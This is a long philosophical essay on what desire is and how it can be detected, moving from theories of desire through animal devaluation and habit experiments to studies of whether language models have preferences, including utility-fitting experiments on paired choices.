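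But the comparison with Wendy isn't very close. Whether the chemicals would applaud or boo depends entirely on how someone arranged them. If we gave Wendy the power to act and changed nothing else, her existing attitudes would determine whether she tried to bring snow or rain.

Milligan adds a second limit, which excludes changes in someone's beliefs about what is desirable or about which acts would help. Without a limit like this, he argues, we could say that Gandhi was disposed to commit mass murder, since he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable. The limit seems right for beliefs about what is desirable, but not for beliefs about which acts would help, because ordinary desires show in what people do when those beliefs change. If Nora thinks there is no tea in the house and then learns there is some in the cupboard, she goes to the cupboard. It would be odd to deny that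 she was disposed all along to go wherever she thought the tea was.

Even so, Döring and Eker don't think that the Weather Watchers have desires. In their view, someone who is sure that she can't help to bring something about can only wish for it, not desire it, as one might wish that Mozart had lived into his seventies. This fits one use of the word "desire", but grief is a difficult case for it. Milligan points out that bereaved people want the dead person back and know that nothing can be done. On Döring and Eker's view, they only wish for this, though the feeling may be as strong as any they have ever had.

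Timothy Schroeder gives other examples of wants that no act could satisfy. Someone may want a committee to decide in his favour without his intervening. The dispositional theory handles this case well because, as Döring and Eker point out, he will be disposed not to interfere, and to stop a well-connected uncle from making phone calls on his behalf.

Schroeder's mathematical example is harder to explain by a tendency to act. A mathematician in ancient Greece who doesn't know whether π is rational may badly want it to be irrational. Perhaps he would act if he believed that some act could make π irrational, but that belief would be absurd, and it is hard to see why his desire should depend on what he would do if he held it.

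Milligan describes a similar, quite ordinary want. A man's best friend has published a theory that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he hopes for his friend's sake that the theory is correct, so he wants the substance to be water. He has no idea how anyone could make it water, and he isn't frustrated enough to do anything else about it.

These cases make it doubtful that every want involves a disposition to act on it, unless we count dispositions that only very remote conditions would trigger. They don't support the view that a creature that cannot move wants nothing. A paralysed person plainly has wants, and the dispositional theory allows for this because she would act on them if she could.

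### Desire as what drives learning

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder proposed that pleasure and the disposition to act are only usual effects of desire. He treats desire somewhat as chemists treat water, which people could recognise by its look and taste before they knew what it was. He argues that actions, pleasures and some kinds of attention are all caused by the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine and produces a kind of unconscious learning. On his theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive this learning.

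In simple models of learning from reward, an animal has an expectation V of how rewarding an act will be. After each attempt it revises the expectation by the rule

new V = V + α(r − V),

where r is the reward it actually received and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a rabbit expects nothing from a new patch of clover and receives a reward of 10. If α is 0.2, its expectation rises to 2, and after a second visit to 3.6. Once it expects 10, another reward of 10 teaches it nothing. On Schroeder's theory, the rabbit wants clover because its representation of getting clover supplies the reward in this process. It would still want clover if it had no way of going back to the patch.

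Carolyn Morillo had earlier held that the activity of the reward system is pleasure, and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Against her view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that rats that have lost their reward systems can still take pleasure in tastes, and that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the system. This evidence supports Schroeder's claim that the system is one cause of pleasure and not pleasure itself, but it doesn't show that desire is a form of learning.

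Schroeder's theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel could want sunny days, so long as it represented them and learned from them in the right way. The Weather Watchers might therefore have desires, but because of how they learn rather than what they feel. The man who turns on radios would want them on only if representing a radio as being on drove his learning.

On Schroeder's theory, a creature that can't learn from reward wants nothing. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) cites evidence of such learning in rodents, birds, bees, flies, cockroaches, crabs, lobsters and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. He describes nematode worms as apparently incapable of it, although dopamine affects how they move. If so, the theory implies that lobsters can have desires but nematodes can't. It needn't exclude creatures with a different chemistry, because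 it defines desire by a kind of learning rather than by dopamine.

Schroeder's theory has more difficulty with an animal whose inborn tastes never change. Spurrett thinks such an animal could rank its options without being able to learn, though he doesn't know of a real one. Suppose it looked for food when hungry, tried another route when something blocked its way, and stopped when it was full. Schroeder would have to say that it never wanted food. He could reply that science often corrects our first ideas about what belongs to a kind, as it did when people learned that whales are not fish. This is a fair reply about real animals, if learning, action and pleasure share a cause in them, but it is less convincing about an imaginary animal that acts this way and cannot learn. The example suggests that learning from reward is good evidence of desire but not what desire consists in.

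### A machine that looks everything up

Animals that learn differently will eventually behave differently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block asked whether inner workings could matter even if two systems would behave alike in every possible situation. His example is a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour.

Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list all the ones in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine then replies only by searching this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the person answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

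Block's argument is about intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason:

1. The machine can respond sensibly to anything a person might type during the hour.
2. The machine has no intelligence of its own, because it only repeats what its programmers thought of.
3. If the ability to respond sensibly were enough for intelligence, the machine would be intelligent.
4. So that ability isn't enough, and it matters how a system produces its responses.

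He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only using each one's moves against the other. The moves are excellent, but they are not evidence that Jones is good at chess.

Block extends the argument to a robot that moves about. If its senses can distinguish only finitely many situations, programmers could in principle write a table of every sequence of sights, sounds and smells it might meet, with a suitable movement for each. For a rabbit, this table would be the policy π written out in full. A robot rabbit that used it would pass every behavioural test for wanting safety, including tests nobody ever ran, even though no part of it represented safety or compared routes.

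In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke gave an example that applies more directly to belief and desire. He imagined a human-looking body whose movements a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human being would do, given each possible past and each present stimulus. The argument against the interpretive account is then:

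1. The body does, and would do, just what a person with ordinary beliefs and desires would do.
2. If behaviour and circumstances settle what a subject wants, the body has the desires of an ordinary person.
3. The body has no desires, since the computer only matches stimuli to entries on a list.
4. So behaviour and circumstances don't settle what a subject wants.

A defender of the account can say that the desires of Stich's puppets belong to the Martians, but that reply doesn't work here because no Martian decides what the body will do. The programmers are poor candidates too, since it would be strange to say that they want tea when the body asks for it.

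The radio link is less important than the list, since a person whose brain sat in a laboratory and controlled her body by radio would presumably still want things.

### Could such a machine exist?

The obvious objection is that nobody could build these machines, because their tables would be too large. Block considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A rabbit's table would also be enormous. Even if the rabbit met one of only ten distinguishable situations each second, a table covering a single minute would need about 10⁶⁰ entries.

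Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. A single imaginable exception refutes the claim that intelligence is by definition the ability to respond sensibly, even if no one could build the machine. He also suggests that the machine might not break the laws of nature, if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible and can store unlimited information in a small space.

This reply is a good defence of a claim about what intelligence or desire is, but the size of the table matters when we ask what behaviour is evidence for. No real machine could store a table like Peacocke's, so anything that behaves as flexibly as a person over many years must produce its behaviour some other way. Its behaviour is therefore strong evidence about its mechanism, even if behaviour alone doesn't make it true that it wants anything. The evidence is much weaker for simple systems such as a thermostat,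 whose table needs only two entries, one for a cold room and one for a warm room.

### Adding a condition on inner causes

A defender of the interpretive account could insist that the table-driven body does have desires. A more attractive response is that the best interpretation has to fit both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it. For example, the desires it assigns might have to correspond to inner states that help cause the actions those desires are supposed to explain. Lewis could accept this easily, since he assumed that the interpreter knew every physical fact about Karl, including facts about his brain. It would be a larger change for Dennett, who held in 1981 that reliable prediction from the intentional stance is enough for desire.

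Block discusses a similar change to the definition of intelligence. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that intelligent systems must keep their searches from growing exponentially, and one could add this requirement to exclude the machine with the list. Block answers that anyone who adds a condition on inner processing, however slight, has given up the view that behaviour is enough. Likewise, if the interpretive account of desire included such a condition, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one of them might want anything.

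A condition that excluded only lookup tables would also look arbitrary. Block imagines another machine, which calculates the movements of every particle in your body and makes a robot behave as you would. He thinks this machine wouldn't be intelligent either, although it has no list of replies. That is much less clear than in the first case, because the machine's calculations would include something corresponding to every state of your brain. An interpretivist needs a reason to treat the two machines alike or differently, and excluding lookup tables doesn't provide one.

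The concession is limited, because an inner condition could determine whether a system has desires at all while interpretation still determined which ones it had. The condition needn't require a human brain, or even neurons. Block would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information differently, since his argument excludes only certain ways of producing intelligent behaviour. But accepting such a condition would bring the interpretive account closer to the view that a desire is an inner state with a particular function.

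### Why an animal might rank its options

Natural selection could have given rabbits separate responses, such as running from foxes and eating when there is grass, though it can't have given them a complete table. Spurrett asks why it might also have given them an inner ranking of options. He calls the states that make up this ranking "preferences" and says they represent how much an animal can expect to gain from an action or situation. He distinguishes preferences from desires because preferences belong to parts of the animal's control system and need not be conscious or figure in its reasoning.

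His argument begins with the difficulty of choosing well when actions have many kinds of advantages and drawbacks. Going to a stream gives a rabbit water but takes time and energy and may expose the rabbit to a fox. Staying in the burrow is safe, but the rabbit gets thirsty. Which is better depends on how thirsty the rabbit is and how close the fox is, and both keep changing. The rabbit has to use the same muscles for every purpose, so doing one thing usually means giving up another.

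Conflicts between separate responses become hard to manage when there are many responses. An animal with 20 possible acts that settled each conflict with a separate rule would need 190 rules, one for each pair of acts, and the right rule might change with hunger or thirst. If it instead gave each act a value on a single scale, it would need only 20 values at any moment and could do whichever act had the highest. The scale has to be more abstract than calories or water, because the animal is sometimes short of one and sometimes short of the other.

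Animals can manage some conflicts without any ranking. Sea slugs will eat almost anything, but while they lay eggs they release a hormone that stops them from eating. Because laying suppresses eating, they don't need to give their own eggs a low value. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has suggested that a fairly fixed order of priorities may be enough for most animals. Spurrett objects that fixed priorities waste opportunities. For example, a rabbit that always put the smallest gain in safety ahead of any amount of food would starve in its burrow.

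Experiments provide some direct evidence of inner rankings. In experiments that Spurrett describes, monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one of them and received juice as a reward. Before each eye movement, the activity of the neurons linked to each target varied with how much juice the monkey could expect from looking at it. Other experimenters gave rats a choice between electrical brain stimulation and a sugar solution, and found that the rats traded one off against the other. The experimenters concluded that a brain *must* put competing rewards on a common scale to make orderly choices. Spurrett claims only that a common scale is one good way to do this, and that selection will favour it when its benefits outweigh the resources needed to build and run it.

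He doesn't expect real rankings to be perfectly consistent. Brains tend to register differences relative to whatever else is present, so adding a poor option can shrink the represented difference between two better ones. An animal could therefore have an inner ranking and still break the economists' rule that irrelevant alternatives shouldn't affect choices. Inconsistent choices, such as those of the starlings, are weak evidence that an animal has no ranking.

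An animal may also rank some of its options and not others. A rabbit might compare patches of grass finely but bolt whenever danger passed a fixed threshold, so that its preferences about grass played no part in its flight from a fox. If hungry rabbits let a fox come closer before they ran, food and danger would affect the same decision. Spurrett warns that even this wouldn't show that one ranking covers everything the animal does, because hunger might simply raise the threshold for running.

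## Experiments that tell a goal from a habit

One rabbit may bolt whenever danger passes a fixed threshold, while another runs because it expects its burrow to be safe. Both will usually end up safe, so we can't tell them apart by watching them in an ordinary field. Psychologists therefore put animals in situations they did not evolve to handle, where a familiar act has a new result or a familiar result has lost its value.

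### Two conditions for acting on a goal

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a strict rule for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The action must depend on a belief about its result, such as the belief that pressing a lever produces food, and on a present desire for that result. The belief and desire must also make the action reasonable. If a nervous job applicant sweats because he wants the job and believes he is losing it, his sweating fails this last condition, because he doesn't sweat in order to get the job.

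Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend this rule against the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff. They accept that beliefs and desires may cause reactions like sweating in animals too, but ask how an observer could tell such reactions from ones that beliefs and desires did not cause.

Experimenters test for the belief by changing what the act achieves, for example by giving a rat the same food whether or not it presses. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals then become less likely to perform the act. Experimenters test for the desire by making the food less attractive, which psychologists call devaluation.

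An animal can fail the second test even though it acts on a desire. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that worked for a sugar solution while hungry and were then tested while thirsty. Thirst, which one would expect to change how much they wanted the solution, changed their behaviour only if they had already had a chance to consume the solution and dry food pellets while thirsty. Apparently a rat has to learn by experience what a drink is worth to it when it is thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might have concluded that the rats had no desire for the solution.

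Heyes and Dickinson argue that some results must count as evidence against attributing a desire. Otherwise, they warn, we will end up saying that sunflowers turn to the light because they want to.

### Making the food worthless

The standard devaluation experiment dates from 1981, when Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats would go on working for a food that had made them ill. It had three stages:

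1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They also received another food that did not depend on pressing.
2. Away from the lever, one group ate the pellets and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings they ate fewer pellets. The control rats also became ill, but not after eating the food they had pressed for.
3. Both groups went back to the lever, which no longer produced any food.

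The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control rats did.

On an older theory of learning, a reward strengthens a link between a stimulus, such as the sight of the lever, and a response, such as pressing it. The reward isn't part of what the animal learns. Nothing had happened at the lever to weaken the link, so the theory predicted that both groups would press equally often.

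The test had to take place without food, because if pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. Since none arrived, the rats that pressed less must have drawn on what they had learned earlier, in two different places. The control group shows that neither illness alone nor the injections caused the difference.

Another possible explanation is that the lever and the box reminded the rats of the pellets, so their disgust spread to everything nearby. Experimenters can address much of this worry by using two acts and two foods. In one design, a rat presses a lever for pellets and pulls a chain for sugar solution, then eats its fill of one of them. The rats cut back mainly on the act that used to produce the food they are now full of. A dislike of the whole box, or a general loss of appetite, would have reduced both acts.

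### What devaluation shows about the deflationary reading

The drop in pressing is good evidence that the rat was not pressing the lever just for the sake of pressing. Some animals might enjoy working a lever, but the experimenters changed only the food, not the lever or the movement. A rat that pressed for enjoyment would have had no reason to press less.

The single-act version of the deflationary reading is consistent with this result only because it makes no prediction about later presses. A deflationist can instead adopt the policy version and say that the rat wanted to press often until the pellets made it ill, and less often afterward. No devaluation experiment could refute this, but it is no more useful for predicting the rat's behavior than it was for the rabbit's, because we still need to know whether the rat likes the pellets.

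The deflationist could also say that the rat did want to press the lever for its own sake, but that illness made it enjoy pressing less. This is a better reply, since food poisoning can put people off a restaurant they used to enjoy for its music. But we would need to know why illness from food eaten elsewhere would make the rat enjoy the lever less and not the chain. The obvious answer is that the rat connects the lever with that particular food, which is most of what the ordinary reading claims.

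Some animals learn little more than a movement. Suppose a rat starts in the south arm of a cross-shaped maze and finds food by turning left into the west arm. If an experimenter then starts it in the north arm, a rat that has learned to turn left will go east, while one that has learned where the food is will turn right and go west. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* reports that rats that head for the place respond when the food is devalued, while those that repeat the turn do not. The rats best described by their movements alone are therefore the ones whose behaviour depends least on what they want, so it seems better to say that they have a habit of turning left than that they want to turn left.

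The devaluation experiment doesn't show exactly what the rat wanted. It may have wanted to taste the pellets, to feel full or simply to eat. The experiment also doesn't show that the rat felt anything, so someone who thinks desires require feelings will want further evidence.

### When practice turns an action into a habit

Chappell (2005), in *What Behaviour is About*, asks whether animals pursue goals or are "mindless stimulus-response automatons". The answer may differ for the same rat at the same lever, depending on how long it has been trained. After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food. After extensive training, they often go on pressing for it. Psychologists then call the pressing a habit, meaning that the lever and its surroundings trigger it regardless of how much the rat now values the food. This effect of extensive training is not entirely secure even in rats.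 López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a 1982 study for it and a 2002 study against it.

A habit can begin as an action with a goal. The overtrained rat may have learned to press the lever because it wanted the pellets, but an observer who saw it only after overtraining would be wrong to infer that it still wanted them.

The same change has been much harder to produce in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had practised for one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to find such an effect.

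In one of these experiments, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised with each warning signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that only the other wrist could still be shocked. The students' responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. Students with more practice were not significantly worse at adjusting.

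Another experiment closely followed Tricomi's, using popcorn and M&Ms. People who trained for one day pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those who trained for three days pressed about 11,400 times. But both groups cut back to a similar extent on the snack they were full of. De Wit and colleagues note that still longer training might have produced habits. Rats in the original experiments also had only one response to learn, which may make a habit more likely.

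Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also found no effect of longer training. But in both, most people kept pressing for the devalued snack after only one day of training. The researchers suggested that the task produces habits so quickly that further practice makes little difference.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full of M&Ms may want to earn more to take home. To avoid this problem, they rewarded 107 students with money and then announced that one of the two rewards would now cost them money. Most students responded much less for that reward. Those who adjusted least also tended to rate it as more pleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. Forty of the 52 students who trained for three days were in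 the group that adjusted strongly, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one day. More practice seems to have helped them understand the task.

If an animal keeps working for a food after a devaluation, it may be acting from habit, or the devaluation may not have worked. Experimenters can check whether the devaluation worked by offering the food directly, as they did with the rats that refused the sucrose pellets.

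Practice does sometimes give people habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a mobile phone game made people less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed. In other experiments, people made well-practised responses by mistake when they had very little time to prepare, but not when they had longer. People may therefore have the habit but suppress it when they have time. Changing what the act achieves has not worked any better as a test. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a version in which responding prevented the reward, and could not detect habits that way.

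### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Devaluation changes how much an animal wants a result, whereas the psychologist Wayne Hershberger (1986) changed what the animal had to do to get it. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, he tested 40 hungry chicks in a narrow runway with a food cup that moved whenever they did. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's Alice, who could reach things in the looking-glass world only by walking away from them.

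For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick stood at a distance g from the cup and walked a distance d towards it, the new distance was

g − d + 2d = g + d.

The cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so walking towards it drove it away. If the chick walked a distance d away from the cup, the cup followed and the gap shrank from g to g − d. For the control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could still reach it by walking towards it, but this took twice as many steps as reaching a stationary cup.

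Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time. In some groups only the food cup moved, while in others everything the chick could see moved with the cup.

| What moved | Cup moved twice as far as the chick | Cup moved half as far as the chick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the cup | 35% of trials successful | 99% |
| Everything the chick could see | 22% | 94% |

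When Hershberger switched off the machinery at the end, every group succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials. So the chicks that had failed earlier could walk to food and were willing to eat it.

The results are strong evidence that most of these chicks did not choose their steps by knowing what the steps would achieve. A chick that knew this would have learned to walk away from the cup. But the chicks may still have wanted the food. Hershberger interprets a chick as having the goal of making the food loom larger in its view, with its legs automatically working to close the gap. In the looking-glass runway this correction widened the gap, just as a thermostat wired backwards would heat a room that was already too hot.

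Alternatively, the chicks may have had no goal and approached the cup because they had learned to associate it with food. *Animal emotion* explains that when a lit key signals food, pigeons will peck at it as if they were eating, even if pecking makes food less likely. We can't tell from Hershberger's figures which explanation is right. A deflationist might add that the chicks wanted only to move towards the cup. This fits most of the chicks fairly well, but it fits less well with those that snatched a beakful of food as the cup receded.

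Allen and Bekoff defended the chicks by pointing out that they got food on about 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to keep them believing that approaching it worked. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the case of a pigeon whose pecks at a signal for food cancelled the food. At first the pigeon pecked steadily and got nothing, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pigeon stopped pecking. Then the food came again, the signal regained its attraction, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

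The pigeon began pecking again after food arrived while it was *not* pecking. A pigeon that understood the arrangement would have taken this as a reason to keep still, which would have served it well. Some of the chicks did something similar. When only the cup moved, nearly every chick learned at some point to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked where the chick would meet the cup. Later the chicks began turning towards the food too early and chased it away again.

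One chick did much better when everything it could see moved. It faced the side of the runway, kept its head up and sidestepped until it was level with the glitter tape, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the others. Hershberger concluded that it had found a way around the task and had not learned to reverse its approach. Still, it tried a new means after the old one had failed, which is some evidence that it was pursuing food and not just repeating a movement.

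### The wasp that checks her burrow

Philosophers have often used a digger wasp called *Sphex* to illustrate mindless behaviour. In the usual story, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She does this forty times and never takes the cricket straight in.

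*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces this account to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions by one wasp, but he also found a colony of the same species whose wasps stopped repeating the routine, some after only two or three attempts, and dragged the cricket straight in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story in 1963 without the exceptions, although the book he apparently took it from mentioned a contrary result in the same paragraph. Dennett and the writer Douglas Hofstadter then made Wooldridge's version famous.

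Later observations were mixed too. In America, George and Elizabeth Peckham found that a *Sphex* wasp took her grasshopper straight into the nest after four to seven repetitions. In the largest test Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann moved the prey up to 15 times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, and ten stopped repeating it. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

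The record therefore shows that some of these wasps can change the routine, but not that they understood what the visit was for, since a response may simply weaken with repetition. One wasp of a related species gives better evidence of flexibility. Her caterpillar kept sliding down a sandy slope before she could turn round and seize it. After six failures she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned.

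A wasp that repeats its visit to the burrow may still have a goal. Some wasps go in to turn round so that they can pull the prey in, and parasites may enter while a wasp is outside. Brockmann thought that repeating the visit helps to stop prey from getting stuck. Moving the cricket does not make the visit useless or the cricket worthless, so the experiment is a poor substitute for devaluation. It can reveal a routine, but it is weak evidence about whether the wasp wants anything from that routine.

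### Paying to get through a door

None of these experiments measures how strongly an animal wants something. Researchers measure that by making the animal work harder and harder for the same thing. In *Animal economics* (2008), Seaman and colleagues had female laboratory rabbits push through weighted doors for food, contact with another rabbit, a raised platform or an empty cage. They took the heaviest door a rabbit would still push as the measure of how much it wanted what was on the other side. The rabbits worked nearly as hard for company as for food.

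The comparison with the empty cage is evidence that the rabbits didn't only want to push doors. A rabbit that cared only about pushing should push equally hard at every door, because the movement is the same whatever is behind it. The comparison also shows that the rabbits didn't just want to leave the cage they were in. It does not rule out habit, because a rabbit could have a stronger habit of pushing one door than another. One could test for this by making the food behind a door worthless to the rabbit and seeing whether it still pushed.

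In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough let caged mink push through weighted doors into several compartments. One had a pool, others had things such as an extra nest or toys, and one was empty. The mink pushed the heaviest doors to reach the pool. The researchers then shut them out of different compartments for a day at a time and measured the cortisol in their urine, a hormone that rises under stress. Cortisol rose about as much when the mink could not reach the pool as when they had no food, but it did not rise when they lost the extra nest or the empty compartment.

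The mink's cortisol rose when they lost access to the pool but not when they lost access to the empty compartment, which suggests that being unable to swim frustrated them. This is a different kind of evidence from how hard the mink worked to reach the pool, and it counts against the deflationary reading, on which a mink wants whatever it does that day and so can't be frustrated. A deflationist can say that the rise in cortisol is one more thing the mink's body does, but that doesn't explain why it follows the loss of the pool and not of the empty compartment. Cortisol also rises with exertion and excitement, so the measurement doesn't prove that the mink felt bad. These mink had also used the pool before, so their reaction doesn't show that a mink that had never swum would miss swimming.

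## Language models and the evidence from their choices

A mink can't say that it misses its pool, so researchers had to use weighted doors and hormone tests. Researchers can ask a chatbot what it wants and give it the same choice thousands of times, but both its answers and its choices are hard to interpret.

A large language model takes in text and gives every possible next word a probability (strictly, every possible "token", which can be part of a word). A chatbot picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict huge quantities of human writing, then adjust it to give answers that people or other programs rate highly. Since people often write about their wants, a good predictor of human writing would talk about wants whether or not it had any. "I'd love to talk about poetry" is therefore much weaker evidence of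 a want when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that people converse for reasons. Someone asks the way to the station because she wants to know it and believes the person she asks may be able to tell her. A model can produce the same question, and the dispute is about whether it does so because of anything like her desire to know.

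Asking a language model the same question thousands of times adds only limited evidence about its preferences. Each answer usually comes from a new conversation with no memory of the others, so the answers show very precisely how the model responds to that wording. Psychologists had to change the food to find out what a rat wanted, because counting more lever presses would not have told them. Likewise, the most informative experiments on language models change something about the choice.

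### Representing a board and wanting to win

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The model wasn't using a lookup table, because there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

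But this model was only predicting legal moves. It represented the board, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it wanted to win.

Goldstein and Levinstein look for stable dispositions to act as evidence of desire, and they leave open whether language models have them. They think belief requires such dispositions too, so they don't conclude that models have beliefs in the full sense. Still, most of their evidence is about how models represent the world, which supports attributing beliefs to them more than desires.

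Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence about action comes from games and from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. An agent may divide a task into steps, write some code, test it, and try something else when the test fails. This behaviour is clearly goal-directed, since the agent reaches the same goal in different ways. But they give several reasons to hesitate before calling it desire: the user sets the goal, the agent usually starts each session with no memory, and its training may have produced a mix of tendencies with no clear order.

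The first two reasons seem fairly weak. An employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it, and a man who has lost his memory can want lunch. The patchwork is more serious. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to attributing beliefs and desires to these models, because a slight change in a question can produce very different behaviour. If that happens often enough, no set of desires will explain much of what a model does.

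### Whether a model can mean what it types

Some philosophers think that a model's statements about its wants have no meaning at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So the words that language models produce have no meaning.

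Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example in which a woman called Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently. They extend the point to all words, because marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves and a speaker's intentions help determine which conventions apply. For example, a Canadian who mentions a boot means footwear, while a British speaker may mean part of a car.

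For the second premise, they argue that a model trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, and that neither its training nor its way of processing information gives it the attitudes that meaning requires. The Othello experiment is some evidence against the first claim, because the model encoded the board though it was trained only on lists of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that some models now learn from images as well as text.

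Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to show that models lack preferences. A rabbit's choice of burrow has no linguistic meaning either, but it is still evidence of what the rabbit wants. If typing "A" opens one door and typing "B" opens another, a researcher can study which door a model opens without assuming the letters mean anything to it. The argument also gives no independent reason to deny that models have wants, because its second premise already assumes that they lack closely related states.

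Model-written sentences might instead inherit their meaning from the human writing behind them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend this idea, even for new text, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, though they also raise a challenge to it. If the idea is right, "I want to talk about poetry" could be meaningful even if nobody behind the sentence wants to talk about poetry, much as "I miss you" is meaningful on a greeting card that nobody has bought yet.

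### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the experiment that started most of the recent debate. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

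Since models don't always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

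These functions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle of preferences. A utility function can fit choices without describing anything inside the chooser, but this much consistency is still evidence that the answers weren't arbitrary.

The order might have been only a learned way of answering "A or B" questions, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they trained a small model to give the "A or B" answers that a simulated assembly of citizens would give. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Before training, it named its highest-utility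 option in open questions 36.6 per cent of the time; afterwards, it did so 30 per cent of the time. This suggests that its open answers had largely changed along with its "A or B" answers, which we wouldn't expect if the latter were only a habit tied to the format.

Some answers clearly did depend on the format. When GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, had no clear favourite, it often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. They averaged the results from the two orders, so that always picking "A" counted as an even split, and found that the utility functions then predicted choices better. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the models simply had a habit of picking one letter when nothing else decided the choice.

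The most widely discussed results were about human lives. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did so by fitting the utility of saving N lives in each country to a curve,

U(N) = a ln N + b.

If two countries have the same a, one life in Japan is worth as much as N lives in the United States when

N = exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a).

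If a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight tendency to favour one country produces a very large exchange rate. The ten-to-one figure is therefore a poor guide to how strongly GPT-4o favoured anyone.

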